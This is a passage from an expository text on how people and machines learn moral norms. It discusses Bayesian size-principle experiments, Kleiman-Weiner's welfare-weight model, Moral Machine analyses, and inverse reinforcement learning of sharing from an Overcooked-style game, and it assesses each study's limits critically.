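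People of all ages applied the rule more widely than the model did. Partington and colleagues suggest that people expect rules to be inclusive until they learn otherwise. That probably explains part of the difference, but no single prior fits the adults' results. The model would need prior odds of about 240 to 1 for an inclusive rule to reach 28% in the first row, but only about 2 to 1 to reach 48% in the last. Adults evidently responded to group size much less strongly than the model did. They may have treated the four violations, all shown in one video, as little more than one piece of evidence. A model that counted them as a single example, with prior odds of 3 to 2 for an inclusive rule, would give 23%, 43% and 55%, which is much closer to the adults' results. This is a guess made after seeing the results, and testing it would require a new experiment.

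Adults also reported less certainty than the model predicts. When the violators came from the 20% minority, the model predicts that people will be almost certain of the rule, but participants rated their confidence that they knew it at an average of 4.4 out of 7. The experiment supports the claim that people consider where examples come from more strongly than the claim that they weigh the examples as Bayes' rule requires.

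Many psychologists attribute parochial norms to a bias towards groups. In experiments by Steven Roberts and colleagues, children heard that Hibbles eat one kind of berry and Glerks another, and most said it was not okay for a Glerk to eat the Hibbles' kind. One interpretation is that people automatically turn a group's habits into rules for its members. That bias cannot by itself explain the island results, because ribbons were equally common in both groups. *Is children's norm learning rational?* (2021), a meta-analysis covering 1,369 children, also argues that researchers testing for bias should have compared children's answers with what the evidence made probable, rather than with chance. By that standard, a child who infers a parochial rule from parochial evidence need not be biased.

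### Agreement, fit and flexibility

People also have to judge whether a rule holds everywhere or only in some places. May recounts Nichols's comparison with a child in Australia who learns that July is a winter month and then hears people in films call it a summer month. The child could decide that the films are wrong, or that each claim is true in its own hemisphere. Likewise, disagreement about whether cousins may marry can lead people to think the answer depends on the community, whereas wide agreement that stealing is wrong suggests a single answer for everyone.

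Earlier studies had found that people who see wide agreement on a moral claim tend to regard it as universally true. In *Rational learners and metaethics* (2020), Ayars and Nichols report several experiments indicating that people actually infer universality from agreement. They explain this by a trade-off between how well a hypothesis fits the evidence and how flexible it is. The hypothesis that each community has its own standard can fit any pattern of opinion, so it gives each pattern a low probability.

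Suppose a learner hears ten communities each say whether some act is wrong. If there is one answer for everyone, each community gets it right 90% of the time. If each community has its own standard, it is equally likely to say yes or no. Before hearing from any of them, the learner has no idea what the universal answer would be.

- If all ten say the act is wrong, the evidence favours a universal answer by about 180 to 1.
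- If nine say so and one disagrees, it still favours a universal answer, by about 20 to 1.
- If they split five and five, it favours local standards by about 165 to 1.

The learner can dismiss a few dissenters as mistaken, but as their number grows, it becomes more plausible that standards are local than that all the dissenters are wrong. The size principle involves the same trade-off. A wide rule can fit examples that a narrow rule cannot, so it makes each particular example less probable.

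The calculation assumes that the communities reached their opinions independently. Ten care homes with the same owner and handbook provide little more evidence than one. Agreement also shows only that people share a standard. May notes that this way of learning can be rational even when the beliefs it produces are inaccurate.

### Rival explanations

Nativists object that statistical learning leaves the hardest part unexplained, which is where the learner's hypotheses and concepts come from. The model of the island started with two hypotheses and only had to choose between them. A child choosing between act-based and consequence-based rules must already have concepts such as agent, cause, intention and wrong. John Mikhail, a leading nativist, argues in *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011) that people have a moral grammar, a complex and largely unconscious system of rules, concepts and principles.

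Defenders of statistical learning can reply that people use most of these concepts to understand all kinds of behaviour, so having them does not require an innate morality. Nichols observes that every theory of moral learning assumes some starting capacities. This reply works well for the concepts of cause and intention, but less well for the concept of wrong, which is much closer to what the theory is supposed to explain.

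Another nativist objection is that showing how children could learn a distinction does not show that they do. Nativists claim that what children hear makes such learning improbable, not impossible. Recorded conversations offer some support for Nichols, since they suggest that adults mainly tell children what the children themselves should or shouldn't do. May proposes a further test with AI. If machines cannot learn moral rules under the conditions in which children do, that might count against the theory.

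The most serious objection is that the rules taught in these experiments are much simpler than those of everyday morality. Everyday morality includes self-defence, duress, honest mistakes, negligence and a duty to rescue, and many of these require people to compare an act with its alternatives, which a rule about ribbons does not. Until experimenters teach people moral rules this complex by example, the size principle explains only part of what nativists set out to explain.

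Associationists can account for some of the same results more simply. If scolding usually follows acts, bad feelings will attach to acts and not to omissions. Associationists may also be able to explain the island experiment, in which answers varied with group size even though everyone saw four violations. Participants also saw ribbon-wearers in the other group whom nobody had labelled as breaking the rule. They saw 28 of these when the violators came from the minority, but only seven when the violators came from the 80% majority. Someone who simply took unlabelled ribbons to be acceptable could give similar answers without estimating any probabilities. Telling participants the size of each group, without showing them the unlabelled ribbon-wearers, would help to distinguish between the explanations.

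Other researchers, including Fu (2023) in *Do we have a unified moral faculty?*, accept that people learn morality with general-purpose abilities but doubt that those abilities are Bayesian. Endress and Ahmed (2022), in *Generic learning mechanisms can drive social inferences*, compare learning what a group finds acceptable with learning the regular past tense in English, which children manage despite exceptions such as "went". They argue that the number of different cases in which a pattern occurs is important to learning it.

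### Examples chosen for another purpose

The size principle is reliable only if its assumption about how examples reach the learner is correct. People notice someone propping a door open more readily than they notice someone walking past it. Suppose that under the wide rule, 95% of reprimands are for propping, because omissions usually go unnoticed. Three reprimands for propping then favour the narrow rule by only 1.2 to 1, compared with 27 to 1 when examples are drawn evenly from everything the wide rule forbids. A learner who overlooked this would be far too confident that walking past is acceptable.

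People consider why a teacher chose particular examples. In the experiments in *Unspoken Rules* (2018), some participants learned only prohibitions and others learned only permissions. The first group concluded that anything unlisted was allowed, and the second concluded that anything unlisted was forbidden. Each conclusion makes sense if a helpful teacher has listed the exceptions and left out the default. Participants who learned one rule of each kind tended to assume that unlisted acts were allowed, but less so when an act might cause harm.

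A machine trained on records has no such teacher. A care home's manager might compile a file of fire-door violations for a course for night staff, who make up 20% of the workforce, so every example involves a night worker. If a robot treated the file as a random sample of violations, four examples would lead it to favour a rule covering only night staff over one covering all staff by 625 to 1. Ten examples would raise the odds to nearly 10 million to 1, so more data of the same kind would strengthen the robot's mistake.

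The designers could avoid this by telling the robot how the manager selected the cases, so that it could calculate their probability correctly. They could also add violations by day staff, reprimands for omissions, and cases the manager considered acceptable. If the selection method is unknown, the robot should give some probability to the file covering only part of the rule's scope. Partington and colleagues similarly suggest that people's troubling parochial norms may be a case of "garbage in, garbage out", which better evidence could help correct.

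*Learning social rules* suggests asking what a rule is for as another safeguard. It argues that learning a rule differs from understanding it, and that people can improve rules by considering whether they serve their purpose. For example, it is hard to find a purpose for the right to vote that applies to men but not to women. A robot that knew fire doors hold back smoke would have reason to doubt that the rule applied only at night, even if the file contained many night-shift examples.

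## A model of how people learn whose welfare counts

Many moral choices depend on who would benefit. A care home worker with a free half hour might spend it with a relative who lives there, or with two residents who never have visitors. Some communities would expect the worker to choose the relative, while others would call that favouritism. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) proposes how children might learn what their community expects by watching people make such trade-offs.

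In this model, a moral theory is a set of weighted principles for valuing other people. This is narrower than the usual sense, because it covers only how people balance one person's interests against another's.

### From principles to choices

The simplest agent in the model cares only about its own welfare, a single number that stands for everything good or bad that happens to it. An agent with a moral theory also counts the welfare of others:

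utility = w(self) × own welfare + (1 − w(self)) × Σ [a(j) × welfare of person j]

Here w(self) is the weight the agent puts on itself, a(j) is the weight it puts on person j, and Σ adds up the results for everyone else. An agent that needed a separate weight for every individual would have no idea how to treat a stranger, so the model derives the weights on persons from weights on principles:

a(j) = attachment to j + the weights of all the principles that cover j

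Attachment stands for personal feelings that the principles don't explain. It is zero in the calculations below unless stated otherwise. The model has six principles.

| Principle | Whom it covers | How the learner knows who is covered |
|---|---|---|
| Self | The agent | Given in advance |
| Kin | The agent's relatives | Given in advance |
| In-group | Members of the agent's own group | Given in advance |
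| All people | Everyone else, including kin | Given in advance |
| Direct reciprocity | Particular people with whom the agent cooperates, such as friends | Inferred from behaviour |
| Indirect reciprocity | Fellow members of a wider cooperative community, such as friends of friends | Inferred from behaviour |

The weights are positive and sum to one. When several principles cover the same person, their weights are added, so a cousin gets the weight for kin plus the weight for all people.

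Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call this utility recursive because one person's utility includes other people's. In their simulations, the recursion stops after one step, so the agent counts only what happens to each person directly. With more steps, the agent would also care about the people its friends care about.

The agent chooses by the same rule as in inverse planning, where the probability of an action is proportional to e^(β × utility).

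### What one choice reveals

Suppose someone can give 3 units of welfare to a relative or 5 to a stranger, and loses nothing either way. An observer considers two theories this person might hold. Theory A favours kin, and theory B is more impartial. The table shows what each theory predicts when β is 4.

| | Theory A | Theory B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on self | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight on kin | 0.4 | 0.1 |
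| Weight on all people | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Resulting weight on the relative | 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 |
| Resulting weight on the stranger | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Utility of giving the relative 3 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.75 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.75 |
| Utility of giving the stranger 5 | 0.5 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 5 = 1.00 |
| Chance of choosing the relative | 0.88 | 0.27 |

If the observer starts with even odds and sees the actor choose the relative, Bayes' rule raises the probability of theory A to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or 77%. A second such choice raises it to 91%. If the actor had chosen the stranger the first time, the probability of theory A would have fallen to 14%.

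Both theories give the relative's welfare the same weight, so the choice helps distinguish between them only because of what the stranger stood to lose. If each person had been offered 3 units, theory A would have predicted a choice in favour of the relative with probability 0.92 and theory B with probability 0.65, and one such choice would have raised the probability of theory A to only 59%. People reveal most about whom they value when favouring one person means that another misses out on a larger benefit.

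An observer who has settled on theory A can also predict other kinds of choices. With a weight of 0.5 on self, each unit of the actor's own welfare counts for 0.5 and each unit of a stranger's counts for 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The actor will therefore usually make a sacrifice for a stranger only if the stranger gains more than ten times what the actor loses, and for a relative only if the relative gains more than twice as much. A child who merely copied behaviour could not make these predictions, because they have seen neither situation before.

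### Learning about individuals and their group together

People in the same community tend to hold similar theories. The model represents this with a hierarchy, in which each group has an average set of weights and the weights of its members vary around that average. The learner starts without knowing the averages or the individuals' weights and infers both together.

This speeds up learning because everything the learner sees one member do is also evidence about the others. In an invented example, a child has seen enough of a village to know that its people put an average weight of 0.4 on kin, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The child then sees a new neighbour make a few choices, which suggest a weight of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.2. Weighting each figure by one over its variance, as is standard in statistics, gives an estimate of 0.34, still close to the village average. Once the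 child has seen sixteen times as many choices, the standard error is 0.05, and if the choices still suggest 0.1, the estimate drops to 0.16. The learner starts by assuming that the neighbour is typical and gives this up as evidence accumulates, so it misjudges unusual people for longest.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the inference on a simulated society of 20 agents in two groups of ten. Each agent had one relative, and a learner watched them make 500, 1,000 or 2,000 choices. In some, the actor could accept a loss to give another agent a larger benefit. In others, the actor decided which of two agents to help. The amounts varied, so no two choices were alike. The learner mostly saw choices made by its own kin and in-group, much as a child mostly sees family and neighbours.

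The learner quickly learned the weights of its kin and in-group, and who belonged to the wider cooperative community. It was slower and less accurate at identifying pairs of individuals who cooperated with each other, because such pairs were rare. It was still quite unsure what members of the out-group valued after 2,000 observations.

That lasting uncertainty is a strength. The manager's file of fire-door violations misled the robot because someone chose which violations to include. In this simulation, the selection affects which people the learner sees but not which of their choices it sees, so the learner stays uncertain about outsiders instead of being misled about them. A child who saw outsiders only when they quarrelled with the child's family would be misled.

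The simulation shows that the inference works when its assumptions are true. The 20 agents chose by the same formula that the learner used to interpret them, and no children took part. The learner saw 500 choices, an average of 25 per agent, which is not especially sparse evidence. In the cross-cultural games described earlier, children moved towards local adults' standards, which fits the model but fits slower and simpler kinds of learning equally well.

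The learner also starts with a great deal of information: the six principles, who is related to whom, and who belongs to which group. This may be reasonable for kinship. But the in-group principle is supposed to cover any affiliation a culture treats as morally relevant, such as religion, nationality or gender, and much of what a child has to learn is which of these matter. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used two groups of the same size with similar values, and they acknowledge that real people belong to many overlapping groups.

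The model's "group norm" also differs from a norm in the sense used so far. It is the average of what members value, and a group can have an average without anyone demanding that others conform to it. The landlords who misjudged one another's willingness to rent to unmarried couples show that the average attitude can differ from the perceived expectation. A robot that inferred the average weights in a care home would know what the staff tend to care about, but it would still need evidence of blame or approval to learn what they require of each other.

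### How learners choose their own values

A learner who knows what others value must still decide what to value. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose that learners have preferences about which moral theory to hold, and they model two of these preferences.

The first, external alignment, is a preference for sharing the values of the people one values. The learner chooses weights that make this score as high as possible:

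score = −Σ over people j [a(j) × Σ over principles (learner's weight − j's weight)²]

The score falls as the learner's weights move away from other people's, and it falls fastest when they move away from the weights of the people who matter most to the learner. If the learner's regard for each person stays fixed, the best weights are an average of everyone's, weighted by that regard. Suppose a child values a caregiver three times as much as an admired teacher. If the caregiver puts a weight of 0.1 on all people and the teacher puts 0.5, the child will settle on 0.2.

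But a learner's regard for others can change. A child who starts out attached only to a caregiver takes on the caregiver's values. If those include a high weight on the in-group, the child begins to value its other members and take on some of their values too. In the simulations, children strongly attached to their caregiver ended up with nearly the caregiver's weights, while weakly attached children ended up closer to their group's average. Learners could also take their values from a moral exemplar such as Martin Luther King Jr., but a demagogue could narrow their values in the same way.

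External alignment only mixes values that people already hold, so it cannot explain how a society comes to value people whom hardly anyone valued before. That is the role of internal alignment, a preference for a moral theory that fits one's own feelings:

score = −Σ over people j [a(j) − the weights of the principles that cover j]²

The first term is how much the learner values someone, including any personal attachment. The second is how much the learner's principles imply that this person should count. When the two differ, the learner can reduce the gap by changing the weights on the principles. One of the paper's examples is a father with homophobic views who discovers that his child is gay. He values the child more than his principles imply he should. If he puts less weight on the in-group and more on all people, the gap closes, and other gay people also come to matter more to him.

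The effect depends on whom the learner becomes attached to. In simulations that started with narrow values, attachment to someone in the in-group shifted weight from kin to the in-group. Attachment to an outsider who belonged to the wider cooperative community shifted it to indirect reciprocity. When the outsider was not part of that community, the weight on the principle covering all people rose, because no other principle included the outsider. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe these routes to change as loving a saint, whose values one can copy, and loving a sinner, whose welfare matters even though one would not want to copy their values.

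Internal alignment gives a learner some ability to criticise the values around it. In the home where staff talk over residents with dementia, a carer who grew fond of one such resident might come to treat the others differently. But internal alignment makes values consistent and does not necessarily make them better. When the researchers made learners hate one person instead of growing attached to them, the learners' values narrowed. The father could also close the gap by caring less about his child, or by redrawing the in-group so that his child is the one exception.

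Designers who want to build external alignment into a robot must also decide whom it values at the outset, because a robot has no equivalent of a child's attachment to a caregiver. If they chose the home's management, the robot would first learn the management's values, and how far it moved beyond them would depend on how much the management valued residents.

### Fast and slow moral change

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues then ran the learning process over many generations, with each generation learning by watching the one before it. They began with a society whose members put most of their weight on kin and the in-group.

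An impartial exemplar could change the society's values within one generation, and the change was larger when the exemplar reached 75% of learners rather than 25%. The shift lasted, but it kept growing only if the exemplar went on influencing later generations, as a saint does through stories and rituals.

Without an exemplar, change depended on how many people formed an attachment to someone other than their caregiver, and to whom. When they chose partners at random, values hardly changed if 5% of each generation formed such attachments. At 15%, the society became fully impartial after many generations, and at 25%, impartial principles predominated after three. When people instead formed attachments in proportion to how often they met, they rarely became attached to outsiders, and even at 25% impartial principles took about ten generations to overtake narrow ones. With internal alignment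 switched off, values barely changed at any of these rates.

The simulations suggest why attitudes to gay people have changed faster in some countries than attitudes to other races, religions or nationalities. Gay children are born into families of every kind, so many people discover that they already love someone in the out-group, while people separated by race or religion may seldom meet. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that a lack of continued contact may explain the slower changes. This is plausible, but the simulations cannot test it, because the researchers chose the rates of attachment themselves and didn't fit the model to historical data. Whether a change takes three generations or ten in the simulations depends on those choices, so the results cannot show how long real changes take.

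When a simulated society started out impartial, new attachments within the in-group did not narrow its values. The researchers call this a moral ratchet. It makes sense in the model because people who already value everyone have no inconsistency to resolve when they grow fond of a neighbour. But the simulation included only positive attachments. Since hatred narrowed the values of individual learners, the ratchet might well fail in a society where people also learn to hate.

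### Driverless cars and the Moral Machine

The first large test on human judgements used the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors what a driverless car should do when its brakes fail. Each dilemma offers two outcomes, such as staying on course and killing three elderly pedestrians, or swerving and killing three passengers. By October 2017 over 3 million people from more than 180 countries had given over 30 million answers.

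Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) adapted the model to these dilemmas in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*. They described each outcome as a feature vector, a list of 24 numbers. These count how many of each of 20 kinds of character would be saved, such as old men, pregnant women or dogs, and record circumstances such as whether pedestrians are crossing on a red light. The researchers then converted the 24 numbers into 18 more abstract features. A female doctor, for example, counts once under "female" and once under "doctor", so the model can use what it has learned about other women and other doctors.

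Each respondent has a weight for every feature. The utility of an outcome is the sum of each feature's count times its weight, and the chance of choosing to swerve is:

P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^−(utility of swerving − utility of staying))

As in the earlier model, individuals' weights vary around a group average. Kim and colleagues also let the model learn which weights are correlated. If people who give infants a high weight usually give pregnant women a high weight too, the model can use a person's weight on infants to estimate their weight on pregnant women.

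The researchers took the first 13 answers from each of 10,000 randomly selected respondents and drew samples of 4 to 128 people. They trained the model on eight of each person's answers and tested how well it predicted the other five. They compared it with three simpler models.

| Model | What it weighs | Whose weights it estimates | Does it improve with more respondents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 24 characters and circumstances | One set for everyone | Yes |
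| Abstract features | 18 features | One set for everyone | Yes |
| Separate individuals | 18 features | One set per person, with no link between people | No |
| Full model | 18 features | One set per person, varying around a group average | Yes |

The full model predicted best. Using abstract features worked better than using characters, giving each person their own weights worked better than giving everyone the same ones, and including the group average worked better than estimating each person's weights separately. The group average helped because eight answers to either-or questions are too few to determine a person's 18 weights, so the model also has to use other people's answers.

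In this test, Kim and colleagues treated each random sample of visitors to a website as one group. The test therefore shows that pooling people's answers helps to predict individuals, but it does not show that the model can discover what distinguishes one community from another. As a separate illustration, Kim and colleagues estimated the average weights of 99 Danish respondents from 1,287 answers, but they did not check those weights against other evidence of Danish norms.

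Kim and colleagues also found that, among 1,727 American respondents, people tended to answer faster when the model was more certain of their choice. The model had not used response times, so this is some independent evidence that it captured which dilemmas people find hard. Kim's thesis, *A computational model of moral learning for autonomous vehicles* (2018), went on to use response times as evidence too. A quick choice suggests that the person found one option clearly better, so the learner can draw a stronger conclusion from it.

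Even with accurate weights for every individual, a car would still need a way to choose when people disagree. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) learned a model of each of 1.3 million Moral Machine users and combined the models in a simulated vote. To make this fast, they summarised all the voters in a single model. Its accuracy was 98.2% with two options and 95.1% with ten. These figures measure how well the single model represents the voters, but not whether a vote is the right way to decide who should die.

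### Do people and machines infer weights this way?

Moral Machine data show what people choose, but the theory is mainly about how people learn what others value. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) tested this learning more directly. In the first experiment, 83 students watched four computer-controlled characters choose between ways of dividing payoffs and predicted each character's next choice. One character maximised the total, one cared only about itself, one tried to do better than the other player, and one always lowered its own payoff. Different characters often made the same choice, so a single choice was rarely enough to identify a character.

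The researchers scored several models by how much probability they gave to the students' actual predictions, with a lower score meaning more probability. A Bayesian model that tracked how much weight each character gave to its own and others' payoffs scored 5,811. A model that never learned scored 10,684, and one that remembered only the latest choice scored 12,058. The researchers also tried over 15,000 models that sort people into a few types, such as selfish or competitive, and the best of these scored about 8,470. The students evidently treated motives as matters of degree. Stanley and colleagues note that other ways of combining memory with new evidence might fit equally well.

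In a second experiment, 73 students played with each other, taking turns to choose and to predict. Most gave some weight to a stranger's payoff, but about nine times as much to their own, close to the ten-to-one ratio in theory A. At first they correctly expected others to put themselves first, but they also expected others to mind being behind more than being ahead, when in fact players minded being ahead more. Some players preferred to see others do worse. The 2017 model can represent ill will towards a particular person as a negative attachment, but its principles can't have negative weights, so it would have difficulty representing someone who begrudges gains to people in general.

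These experiments support the claim that adults infer how much one person cares about another's welfare. They included no relatives or groups, so the hierarchy that the 2017 model mainly relies on remains untested in people who are learning about each other. They also did not test whether learners adopt the values they infer. Researchers could test this by making children fond of one member of an invented group and measuring whether they become more generous to its other members, as internal alignment predicts.

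Language models have trouble with a related task, inferring what someone else values. *Mind or Message?* (2026) had agents in a social simulation read a transcript and report what one participant valued. The researchers changed only the agent's own private values between conditions. Agents named the participant's top priority correctly 66.6% of the time when their own values matched the participant's, and 51.6% of the time when their values were the reverse. An agent reasoning only from the transcript would have given the same answers in both cases. The agents were partly attributing their own values to the participant, so a test in which everyone wanted similar things would have made them look more perceptive than they were.

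One remedy is to let the machine ask about ambiguous cases. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that such questions could speed up learning, and their model can be used to choose them. In the earlier example, suppose the stranger stood to gain 7 units instead of 5. The probability of choosing the relative would then be 0.83 under theory A and only 0.07 under theory B. If the two theories started out equally likely, one answer in favour of the relative would raise the probability of theory A to 0.92. The best question is the one for which the remaining theories' predictions differ most. A care robot could present such cases to residents as hypothetical choices instead of waiting for a real conflict.

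### What welfare weights leave out

Suppose ten residents would enjoy hearing another resident's private letters read aloud. A robot that had learned only how much each person's welfare counts might read them, since ten people's amusement could outweigh one person's embarrassment. Most people would object that the letters are not the robot's to share, whatever the total effect on welfare.

The Moral Machine data show that people use rules as well as weights for different kinds of character. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, analysed 15 million answers to dilemmas in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They compared three models: one with a weight for each kind of character, one with two rules (a penalty for swerving and a penalty for crossing illegally), and one that combined the weights and rules.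 They also trained a neural network to estimate how predictable the answers were.

| Model | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Two rules only | 63.0% |
| Weights on characters only | 71.9% |
| Weights and two rules | 75.6% |
| Weights, more rules and their combinations | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Always giving the majority's answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

Weights explain most of what can be predicted, but adding two simple rules closed about three-quarters of the gap between the weights alone and the neural network. The final row is a limit for any model that gives everyone the same answer. A model that learns each person's weights, such as Kim and colleagues', could in principle exceed it.

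The researchers found further rules by looking for dilemmas where the neural network and the simpler model disagreed. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), an earlier version of the work, gives the example of a car heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, with a cat crossing legally on the other side. The model with two rules predicted that 41% of people would save the woman, because it added together the penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally, but 78% did. People seemed to follow a rule that humans come before animals, which overrode the rest. The same paper found that the neural network needed over 100,000 answers to overtake the simpler models, so a learner with little evidence will probably still do better with a few well-chosen weights and rules.

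Some of these rules would be troubling for a machine to adopt. In a follow-up experiment, participants choosing between a person and a dog saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than other people. Such data can show that many people are less willing to save criminals, but more of it cannot settle whether a car should act on that attitude.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues recognise that their model omits much of morality. It assumes that all goods can be measured on a single scale, although people often refuse to trade some goods for any amount of others. It does not account for what people deserve for their effort. Its weights also stay the same in every situation, whereas a parent who may rightly favour their own child at home must treat all the children equally when chaperoning a school trip.

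They sketch a way to add rules by subtracting a penalty from utility when an act breaks one:

basic utility = own welfare − d × degree to which the act breaks a rule

Here d is how much the agent cares about that rule. Because each person's utility includes such penalties, an agent who values others also has reason to respect their rules. A carer who sees nothing wrong with eating pork would still avoid serving it to a resident who thinks it is wrong. To use this formula, a learner would have to know which acts break the rule, which is the problem of scope again. The formula also allows a large enough benefit to outweigh a violation, so if enough residents wanted to hear the letters, the robot would still read them.

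## An AI that learned sharing from a cooking game

The welfare-weight model learned from simulated choices and from answers to hypothetical dilemmas, in which respondents give up nothing to save a stranger. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) instead recorded people playing a cooking game in which helping another player slowed the helper down. They then used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to turn the recordings into a reward function for an AI agent, a program that chooses its own actions in the game.

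The finding about toddlers who handed food to a stranger inspired the research, according to the University of Washington, where most of the team worked. The researchers wanted an AI to learn a community's values by observation, as children do. They contrast this approach with Delphi, a model trained on people's judgements of described situations.

### The game and its players

The researchers adapted Overcooked, a commercial video game about running a kitchen. Two cooks work in adjoining kitchens for 60 seconds. To make a soup, a cook puts three onions in a pot, fetches a bowl, fills it and delivers it for 10 points. Each cook has a separate score. The cook on the left has onions close to the stove, while the cook on the right has to walk much further for them. The cook on the left can put an onion on a counter between the kitchens for the other to use, but loses cooking time by doing so.

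Each participant played three rounds. In rounds 1 and 3 they had the easier kitchen, and their partner called for help every time it walked past the counter empty-handed. In round 2 they had the harder kitchen, and a random half had a partner who passed them onions, while the rest had a partner who never did. Participants did not know that the partner was always a computer program.

The team recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino. They expected the Latino participants to share more, because earlier research had described Latino culture as more collectivist. In round 1, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered (standard deviation 0.28), and White participants shared 0.14 (standard deviation 0.21).

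The difference is reliable, but it is only about 0.42 standard deviations, so the two groups overlap a great deal. If sharing followed a bell curve in each group, a randomly chosen Latino participant would share more than a randomly chosen White participant about 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Group membership accounts for only about 4% of the variation between players. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that gender, age, race and political orientation together explain just 8%.

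Men also shared more than women, and they made up 48% of the Latino group but 22% of the White group. The difference in sharing between the two ethnic groups remained significant after the researchers controlled for gender. But the researchers sorted the AI's training data by ethnicity alone, so the agent that learned from Latino players learned from a larger share of men than the agent that learned from White players.

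The groups did not differ significantly in rounds 2 and 3. Participants whose partner had helped them in round 2 shared more in round 3 than in round 1, while those without a helpful partner shared about as much as before. People's willingness to share evidently depended on how others had just treated them, as well as on the values they brought to the game.

### From play to a reward function

The researchers trained the AI on round 1. They cut the recordings into short traces, each starting when a player picked up an onion and ending when the player put it in their own pot or on the shared counter. Of the 2,958 traces, 476 ended with the player sharing.

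The researchers described each moment of a trace with 18 numbers, called features. Six give the player's position relative to the onions, the counter and the stove. Four show which way the player is facing, and four mark progress along the shortest path to the player's own stove with an onion. The last four are yes-or-no values for whether there is an onion on the counter, whether there are onions in the pot, whether the player is holding an onion and whether the other cook is holding one. A small neural network converts the 18 numbers into a single reward for being in that situation.

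At first the network's rewards are arbitrary. Training improves them by repeating four steps:

1. Use ordinary reinforcement learning to train an agent that collects as much of the current reward as it can.
2. Measure how often this agent ends up in each situation.
3. Compare this with how often the human players were in the same situation.
4. Raise the reward for situations that people were in more often than the agent, and lower it for situations that the agent was in more often.

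Suppose people leave an onion on the counter in 16% of traces and the agent does so in 5%. The difference is positive, so the reward for having an onion there goes up, and the next agent shares more. Once the agent behaves much like the players, the difference is small and the reward changes little.

This method, maximum entropy IRL, assumes that people are more likely to take a path if its total reward is higher. It applies the rule from inverse planning to a whole course of action instead of one choice. It produces a single reward function for each group, with no measure of how uncertain that function is.

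The researchers trained one agent on the Latino players' traces and one on the White players'. For comparison, they trained a third only on traces that ended in sharing and a fourth only on traces that did not. They compared the four reward functions using a sharing ratio:

average reward of a path = sum of the rewards at each step / number of steps

sharing ratio = average reward of the sharing path / average reward of the cooking path

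They first rescaled the rewards to lie between 0 and 1. In a made-up example, a sharing path with rewards of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8 averages 0.5. If the cooking path averages 0.7, the sharing ratio is 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71. A higher ratio means the reward function favours sharing more strongly, but the ratio doesn't measure how many onions the agent passes.

The agent trained only on sharing had the highest ratio, followed by the Latino-trained agent, the White-trained agent and the agent that had seen no sharing. This shows little more than that the training worked, since it was meant to reproduce each group's behaviour. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that a program that simply imitated each group would also have reproduced its average. They claim that a reward function has an advantage over imitation because an agent can use it in situations its teachers never faced.

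### Six new kitchens

In the first test of this claim, the researchers rearranged the kitchen in six ways without retraining the agents. In three layouts, sharing an onion took fewer steps than cooking it. In one it took about the same number, and in two it took more. The Latino-trained agent had a higher sharing ratio than the White-trained agent in all six layouts, and both had relatively high ratios in the three where sharing took fewer steps.

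The agents could therefore apply what they had learned to a new floor plan, which a program that had memorised a sequence of moves could not do. But the game, the onions, the 18 features and each agent's reward function stayed the same, so it is not surprising that the two agents kept their order. The researchers did not compare the agents with people playing in the new layouts, so the test cannot show whether people would have reacted to the extra steps as the agents did.

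### From onions to money

The second test replaced the kitchen with a task called "keep or donate". The agent starts with 5 units of money and another agent starts with 2. At each of 100 steps, both pay expenses of 1 unit, or occasionally 2. Every so often the agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units and the other agent receives 2. At every step, the agent decides whether to keep its money or donate 1 unit.

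The researchers connected onions with money by hand, because nothing in the agent's training did. They treated the feature "other agent has onion" as a case of "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" as a case of "I have the resource". They then carried over the values learned in the cooking game.

| Agent | Reward when the other agent has money | Reward when it has money itself |
|---|---|---|
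| Trained on no sharing | 0 | 1 |
| Trained on White players | 0.08 | 1 |
| Trained on Latino players | 0.27 | 1 |
| Trained only on sharing | 1 | 1 |

They also subtracted 1 whenever the agent's own balance fell to zero. With these rewards, each agent learned by trial and error when to donate. The Latino-trained agent donated more often than the White-trained one, even when the researchers changed the length of the task and the odds of the larger expense. Both tended to give when they had plenty and the other agent had run out.

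Most of this result follows from the researchers' mapping. The only difference between the two agents is the reward each gets for the other agent having money, which is 0.08 for the White-trained agent and 0.27 for the Latino-trained agent. A larger reward makes donating more attractive almost by definition, and a programmer who set these values by hand would have seen the same behaviour. Suppose a donated unit would leave the other agent with money for one extra step. If the donor later runs out one step sooner as a result, it loses a reward of 1 and incurs a penalty of 1. Donating is then worthwhile only if the chance of this is less than half the reward for the other agent having money. The White-trained agent would therefore accept a risk of up to 4%, and the Latino-trained agent up to 13.5%.

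The mapping is also open to question. The researchers could have matched "I have the resource" to "agent has onion", which seems more literal than "onions in pot". Each trace also ended when the player put the onion down, so any onion the other cook held during a trace was one it had fetched itself or received earlier. The value of 0.27 therefore does not directly measure how much players wanted their current onion to reach the other cook.

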